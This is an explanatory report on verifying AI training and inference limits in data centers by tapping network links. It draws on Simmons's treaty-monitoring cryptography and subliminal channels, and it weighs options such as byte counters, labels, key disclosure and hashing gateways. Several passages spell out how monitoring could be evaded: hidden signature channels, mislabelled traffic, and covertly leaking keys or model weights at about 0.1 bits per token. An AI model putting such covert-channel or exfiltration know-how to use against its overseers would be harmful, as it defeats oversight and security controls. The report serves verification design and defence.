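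Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked out how to satisfy both sides. The method is called authentication without secrecy, and with a digital signature it works like this:

1. The sensor has a secret signing key inside a sealed case that erases the key if anyone opens it.
2. It records each reading in plain text, with the time.
3. It uses the key to compute a signature, a number that depends on every digit of the reading.
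4. The host reads the whole message and then passes it on.
5. The inspector checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If the host changed a single digit, the check fails.

An inspector who kept a copy of the signing key could still forge a reading that showed a nuclear test and publicly present it as evidence against the host. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons solved this by combining authentication channels from different parties. For example, the host and the inspector could each contribute a signing unit, and a reading would count as genuine only if it passed both checks. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and nobody can forge a reading unless all the parties conspire. The result can also convince an outside arbiter.

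Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed a working sensor and considered only tampering with its data. A signature can't prove that a seismometer is measuring the right ground or that it contains no hidden microphone. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron write that both sides need to trust the equipment. The monitoring party must be able to rely on the measurements, and the host must know that the equipment protects sensitive information.

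### How a signature can carry a hidden message

Simmons also found that a message can be unsafe for a host to forward even if the host can read it. He discovered this through a plan the United States was considering in 1978, which he describes in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). The plan was meant to let the Soviet Union verify how many American Minuteman missiles were placed among 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them.

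ScienceBlogs (2018) describes the proposed equipment as a sealed unit in each silo, with sensors to detect a missile and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. The Soviets would send a query, and the unit would return "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum to prove that the response was genuine. Only the Americans would know which unit was in which silo.

The weakness was that some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same message, so whoever builds the signing device can encode information in the choice of signature. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and illustrated it in 1983 with a story about two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that the warden reads.

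A toy version of the ElGamal signature method shows how it works. A signature is a pair of numbers, r and s, and the device picks a fresh random number each time it signs. Suppose the reading is 5. With the public numbers in this example, a signature is valid if 8ʳ × rˢ leaves the same remainder as 2⁵ when divided by 11. That remainder is 10. Four signatures that the device can produce pass the test:

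| Device's "random" number | Signature (r, s) | Hidden meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 9) | 00 |
| 3 | (8, 7) | 01 |
| 7 | (7, 2) | 10 |
| 9 | (6, 3) | 11 |

For the third signature, 8⁷ × 7² is 102,760,448, which leaves a remainder of 10. The host can confirm that the reading is 5 and that the signature is valid. It can't tell whether the device picked 7 at random or picked it to send the bits "10" to someone who has the same table.

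Ten hidden bits can identify any one of 1,000 silos, because they have 1,024 possible values. In the toy scheme, five signatures would carry those ten bits. The Soviets could then have used the system to learn which silos to target, the information it was meant to hide.

Real signatures use far larger numbers and can hide much more. In the ElGamal method, the random number can be the hidden message, and a receiver who knows the signing key can calculate it from the signature. The same key would also let the receiver forge the device's signatures, which was a drawback for anyone who didn't want to share that power. Simmons returned to this problem in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (1994), this time using the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US government standard.

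The host can close this channel by requiring a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. A promise from the device's builder that the "random" number follows a fixed rule isn't enough, because the host can't check it without the signing key. The device might also send information through the timing of its reports, so the host would need to hold each message and forward it on a fixed schedule.

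### What carries over to a data center

Simmons's method suits a tap that reports byte counts. The tap could sign a plain-text total every hour, and the operator could read the report before passing it on. The operator would know that no other information was leaving, provided the tap could not vary the signature or the timing to carry hidden data.

Even a small hidden channel could leak an encryption key. If each hourly signature could conceal 16 bytes, the tap could leak only about 140 kB a year. Copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about seven million years at that rate, but a 32-byte key would fit into two signatures. If the tap held the link's key to check the content of its traffic, the inspector's government could have that key within two hours and decrypt any traffic it had recorded elsewhere.

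An AI agreement that banned only encryption or padding that "impedes verification" would likely lead to the same dispute that followed SALT II, especially since operators have legitimate reasons to pad traffic. START I avoided much of that dispute by specifying what had to stay readable. It also required parties to describe their data formats, which is a useful model for dealing with NVLink's secret packet format.

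New START's approach would work badly for data centers, because an operator that could choose which pods or weeks to leave readable would choose compliant ones. This selection problem mattered less for missiles because inspectors could count warheads directly. A data center has nothing comparable to count that would show whether a chip was training or serving users.

A missile test is also a brief event that other countries can detect and that the testing country often announces beforehand. Cluster traffic never stops, and a complete record of it would be far too large to hand over. The Minuteman sensor only had to report whether a missile was there, which is easier than recognising training in encrypted traffic.

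Secrecy is also a greater obstacle for data centers than it was for missile telemetry. Someone who has a recording of how a missile flew still has to build the missile, whereas network traffic can contain the model's weights, the valuable product itself. The government that signed the treaty also owned its missile data and could decide to share it. Much of the traffic in a data center belongs to companies and users who took no part in the negotiations, and a government might need new laws before it could let a foreign inspector see any of it.

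## What could an agreement require operators to leave readable?

An agreement could require anything from one byte count a day to the full contents of every packet. The options differ in what the inspector learns, what the operator gives away and whose hardware someone has to trust:

| Requirement | What the inspector learns | What the operator reveals | Who must trust what | State of development |
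|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication without encryption | Everything on the link | The same, possibly including model weights | The operator must trust the tap | In existing standards |
| Clear header fields | Endpoints, connections, perhaps operation types | The same | The inspector must trust the cards that write the fields | Formats exist, but nobody has tested them for inspection |
| Plaintext labels | The operator's account of each transfer | How jobs and models are organised | The inspector must trust the labels or check them | Proposed |
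| Keys disclosed on challenge | Facts about chosen sessions | Their content, to a checking facility | Both must trust the facility | Key storage exists, the facility doesn't |
| Byte counters | An upper limit on the data sent | The volume of business | Both must trust the counter | In everyday use, but not in a form that rival states would trust |
| Padding limits or a declared rate | How far padding can inflate the count | Little | The inspector must trust the tap | Padding standards exist, inspection rules don't |
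| Hashed traffic | Whether content produced later is what crossed the link | Nothing at first, then chosen samples to a facility | Each side trusts only its own processors | Design on paper |

### Authentication without encryption

Link protection usually keeps data secret and lets the receiver detect changes. IEEE's *New requirements and challenges of network link security* lists both among the services of MACsec. An operator can turn off the encryption and keep the tamper detection.

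Since 2006, IPsec has had a mode that authenticates packets without encrypting them. McGrew and Viega (2006), in *The Use of Galois Message Authentication Code (GMAC)*, define it as a special case of AES-GCM. That cipher takes a key, an initialization vector, a text to encrypt and additional data to authenticate without encrypting. It returns the encrypted text and a 16-byte tag. In GMAC, the text to encrypt is empty and the packet's content goes in with the additional data, so the cipher produces only the tag and the content stays readable. Equipment that already supports AES-GCM needs little extra to support GMAC.

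A tap on such a link could copy the gradients, which is far more information than an inspector needs to recognise training. The mode therefore suits links that carry nothing secret, such as the cable that delivers the tap's reports. On other links, the operator would have to trust that the tap discards the payloads.

The tag also proves little to an inspector, because the same key creates and checks it. The operator owns both ends of the link, so it can authenticate any data it chooses. Software could encrypt the data before it reaches the network card, so the agreement would have to forbid that too.

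InfiniBand already leaves its data readable by default, because its keys don't encrypt it. NVIDIA explains that the keys act as access tokens, with one stopping unauthorised devices from changing settings and another controlling which devices can communicate.

### Readable headers and labels

PSP, Ultra Ethernet and the draft EESP can all leave some inner header fields readable while encrypting the gradients. Those fields describe how data moves but not its purpose, so a 64 MiB write looks much the same whether it contains gradients or part of an attention cache.

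nacicankaya, the blog of the researcher Naci Cankaya, proposes that operators label each transfer with its job, the kind of data, the model layer, the position in the text and the training step. The labels would help an inspector who reruns part of the work, because otherwise the inspector would have to search the whole rerun for a matching piece. They would take up very little bandwidth. A 32-byte label on every 4,096-byte payload would add 0.8%, and one label per 64 MiB transfer would add almost nothing.

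Labels could go in the EESP header, which can carry up to 255 bytes of options. These options stay readable, and the receiver can check them for changes. Klassert and colleagues reserve some option codes for private use, so an agreement could define its own label format without waiting for a new standard.

However, a label is only the operator's claim. Cankaya suggests that the operator keep two manifests, or lists of claims. The private manifest describes the work in detail and goes only to a checking facility. The public manifest gives the inspector broad labels, such as whether a range of records contains a file download or an answer to a prompt. The facility can compare any label with the content, so the inspector can use the labels to choose what to check without trusting them.

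Counting bytes is a weaker check, but it exposes no content. In the 70-billion-weight example, transfers labelled as gradients should add up to 276 GB per copy per step. A large flow labelled as attention cache should make the inspector suspicious if it is equal in both directions, because caches flow mainly one way. But an operator who matched false labels to plausible volumes would pass both tests.

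### Handing over keys later

With ordinary encryption, the operator can keep traffic secret while it is in use and open selected parts afterwards:

1. The tap records some of the encrypted traffic.
2. When a session ends, the operator stores its key instead of deleting it.
3. The inspector chooses a recorded period to challenge.
4. The operator gives the keys for that period to a checking facility, which decrypts the traffic and reports only the facts that both sides have agreed to disclose.

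This works because the server's own software normally holds the session keys. In a TEE, the second step fails. The chips agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange inside hardware that the operator can't read, and they erase their secrets after the session, so a recording of the exchange can't be used to recover the key later. nacicankaya concludes that neither the operator nor the chip's manufacturer can recover the key. An honest operator would therefore fail the challenge too, so failing it wouldn't show that an operator was dishonest.

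The two sides would therefore have to agree on an approach before the session starts. They could leave the tapped link unencrypted, or run the checks inside the TEE, which would require both states to trust the chip's maker. nacicankaya also mentions a tap that joins the key exchange, decrypts the traffic and re-encrypts it, but this would be more complex and would probably slow the link.

With ordinary keys, how much traffic each disclosed key exposes depends on how often the port changes keys. Disclosing one key from a 400 Gb/s port running at full capacity would expose 4,320 TB if the port used that key all day, but at most 3 TB if it changed keys every minute.

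The operator should also send the inspector a hash of each key at the start of the session, because AES-GCM doesn't tie a message to one key. A sender can craft a message that decrypts to different texts under two keys. An operator who chose the keys freely could also hide messages in them, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) suggests that both sides generate the keys together at random.

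### Counters and padding rules

A counter that reports only traffic totals reveals less than labels or keys do, but padding makes those totals less informative. An agreement could limit padding to 10% of traffic, but an inspector would find the limit hard to enforce from the encrypted traffic alone, since dummy packets look real. The inspector could enforce it by asking for a sample of keys, because the value that marks an IPsec packet as a dummy is readable after decryption.

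A fixed declared rate is easier to check because the tap only has to confirm that the link never exceeds it. If the rate is low enough, it also works as a bandwidth cap. The operator should have to announce any increase in advance and justify it. Otherwise it could declare a higher rate whenever it wanted to train.

### Hashing traffic now and checking it later

Cankaya and colleagues' design, the Secure Gateway Device, would let an inspector fix a record of the traffic without seeing the content. It sits where data enters and leaves the data center, usually just inside the point where the operator removes the outer encryption:

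1. One part of the device rewrites header fields that could carry hidden messages, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.
2. The inspector's processor computes a hash of the payloads in each group of packets.
3. The processor sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of the same light signal, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
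4. The operator keeps the content. If the inspector later challenges a hash, the operator delivers the matching content to a checking facility, which hashes it again.

The operator and the inspector both contribute to the random values in the first step. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two by writing a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the operator's bits are 1011 and the inspector's are 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, so neither can use it to send a message.

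The design requires the operator to store every byte of the data or be able to reproduce it exactly later. A hash can't be turned back into the data, and changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash.

Storing the traffic at the edge of a data center looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 Hopper GPUs serving users would send about 1,260 petabytes (PB) a year, which would fit on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million. They consider this estimate pessimistic because they assume 200 bytes of formatting around each token and no compression.

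There is too much traffic inside a cluster to store. According to nacicankaya's figures, the scale-out links of just 256 GPUs can carry about 205 terabits per second, or more than 2,000 PB a day at full speed.

The operator could try to recompute this traffic instead, but the result may not match exactly, because computers round numbers at each step and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. According to Cankaya, an exact rerun requires a record of the chip model, the weights, the software, how the work was divided and how many requests were processed together. For links inside the cluster, Cankaya favours having the taps record a small random sample, possibly keeping the sampled data itself rather than a hash of it.

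If the device sees only encrypted packets, the operator must save the session keys along with the content. If a TEE erased its keys, the operator could still store the encrypted packets and match every hash, but nobody could read them.

Hashes can also leak content if each covers too little data. When a hash covers a single token in a predictable wrapper, an inspector can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend wrapping at least ten tokens together or hashing larger groups, such as 100 packets.

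Cankaya and colleagues also found that inexact reruns leave room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, which hashing alone can't prevent. Across 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact reruns would leave less room to hide data.

Nobody has built the whole device, although engineers have built most of its parts for other purposes. Researchers at Rice University, for example, have built a header-rewriting device from a programmable switch, but it assumes a single trusted owner. The checking facility is also still a proposal, and Cankaya knows of no header rewriter hardwired into the simple kind of chip that a treaty would probably need.

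### What readable metadata costs the operator

Even a byte count reveals business information. At nacicankaya's rates, 256 GPUs serving text send 96 MB/s, or about 33 billion tokens a day. A competitor who assumed $2 per million tokens, a price the note uses, could estimate sales of about $66,000 a day.

Finer records reveal more about the operator's models and customers. An inspector who measured 276 GB per copy per step and assumed two bytes per weight could calculate that the model has 70 billion weights. Layer labels would show how many layers the model has, and step labels would show the training schedule. Individual packet sizes at the outside link could reveal what customers are discussing.

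Security standards are moving toward more encryption. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. It places the most sensitive models in isolated "weight enclaves", where accelerators must encrypt everything they send one another, including over NVLink. The keys must stay in hardware that the server can't access, so an operator could not simply save them for an inspector.

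Operators also have reasons to encrypt links between sites. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes draft guidance in which NIST, the US standards institute, warns that attackers could intercept traffic between data centers training a model together. NVIDIA's *Security and identity management* lists MACsec protection for links between its cloud partners' data centers and its own sites.

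Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a workshop on treaty verification found "potential cruxes" in the conflict between Security Level 5 and taps on encrypted traffic, and discussed workarounds.

Authentication without encryption contradicts the draft standard inside a weight enclave, and key disclosure is hard to reconcile with it. Counters fit the standard well. Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware limit on data leaving each enclave and list bandwidth accounting and traffic profiling among the additional safeguards, so a lab that followed the draft would already need much of the equipment an inspector wants. Thiergart also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for bandwidth caps.

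However, the same draft requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of training at several sites that exchange gradients this way once a day. A network counter would not record any of these transfers, so an agreement would need to cover drives as well as cables.

The case against readable metadata is strongest when the inspector works for a rival state. The operator can't take back a record once it has left the building, and each new device could give spies another way in. Labels could reveal a company's methods and still be false. The case for readable metadata is that rivals are unlikely to accept limits they can't check, and checking content requires far more trust than counting bytes. nacicankaya adds that taps on all outgoing links could protect customers by exposing an operator who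 copies their data, which is one of the threats TEEs are meant to prevent.

Some of the harm is avoidable:

- **Aggregation.** Daily totals rounded to the nearest 0.1 TB would still separate 2 TB of answers from 2,400 TB of gradients. They would hide the length of a training step, the hourly demand and the size of each token.
- **Delay.** A month-old total is less useful to a competitor, but a violator also gains a month.
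- **Joint custody.** The tap could encrypt its detailed log so that opening it takes a key from each side. Both would hold a copy, so neither could destroy the evidence, and the agreement could treat a refusal to unlock it as a failed challenge.

Aggregation seems the best place to start, because the inspector loses little by it when checking whether a pod exchanged gradients at every step. It is poorly suited to finding low-communication training.

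### A clause for one declared pod

Suppose an operator declares a pod of 64 Hopper GPUs that only answers users' text prompts. At nacicankaya's rates, the pod sends 24 MB/s, or about 2.1 TB a day. The table shows what a workable clause would have to define, with possible terms for this pod:

| Element | What the parties must settle | Terms for this pod |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Where the boundary runs, and what else can carry data across it | All cables out of the pod, and any drives that people carry out |
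| Fields | What stays readable | Total bytes in each direction, hashes, and a public label for each range of hashes |
| Precision | How detailed the reports are, and when they arrive | Daily totals to the nearest 0.1 TB, one week late, with a sealed minute-by-minute log |
| Measurement | Who owns the devices, and who checks them | The inspector's tap, with a copy of its output for the operator |
| Label checks | How many records the inspector may challenge, and for how long | 300 random records a month, with content kept for 90 days |
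| Exceptions | Which unusual transfers are allowed | Incoming model updates with a day's notice, and maintenance traffic, which still counts toward the total |
| Anomalies | What triggers a response, and what happens next | More than 3 TB sent in a day, or a failed challenge |

Where the boundary goes depends on the declared workload. Cankaya notes that for inference, a few hundred accelerators can form one unit, because prompts and answers cross the unit's edge. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, or taps would have to sample the gradients inside the cluster.

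The costs for this pod are small. If each hash covers 100 messages of one token each, the tap would send the inspector about 2.7 GB of hashes a day. Keeping 90 days of content would take about 190 TB, or seven of the hard drives that Cankaya and colleagues price. The checking facility would cost much more, but many pods could share it.

Now suppose the tap counts 4.2 TB one day. That is far too little to exchange a 70-billion-weight model's gradients at every step. The operator says a software fault sent out a large batch of server logs. The inspector challenges 50 hashes from the hours in question, and the facility finds matching server logs, which settles the matter.

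Cankaya distinguishes between the ways a check can go wrong. If the operator can't produce content that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the content matches but rerunning the model gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. The facility contains separate computers that each side trusts, and if their results differ, the facility releases no result and an investigation follows.

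Cankaya leaves the form of that investigation open because it is partly a political question. For this pod, inspectors might give the operator ten days to explain, then take a larger sample, then open the sealed log, then visit. Testing beforehand would show how often a compliant operator's equipment fails. Without that figure, a violator could blame every mismatch on a fault, or an inspector could mistake ordinary faults for cheating.

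Low-communication training is a harder case. If the pod exchanged four-bit numbers once every 500 steps, it would send about 1.2 TB a day for its share of a run. The operator could serve fewer users, keep the total at 2.1 TB and label everything as answers. The counter would show nothing unusual, but more than half of the data would be mislabelled, so ten random challenges would almost certainly find some of it. If only 1% of the records were false, 300 challenges would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, by Cankaya's formula.

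The operator might instead hide the updates inside real answers, at 0.1 bits per token. This pod produces about 96,000 tokens a second, so sending one 35 GB update that way would take about 11 months.

None of these terms would reveal a model that the operator trained and kept entirely inside the pod, unless the inspector also checked whether the declared answers account for all of the GPUs' working time.
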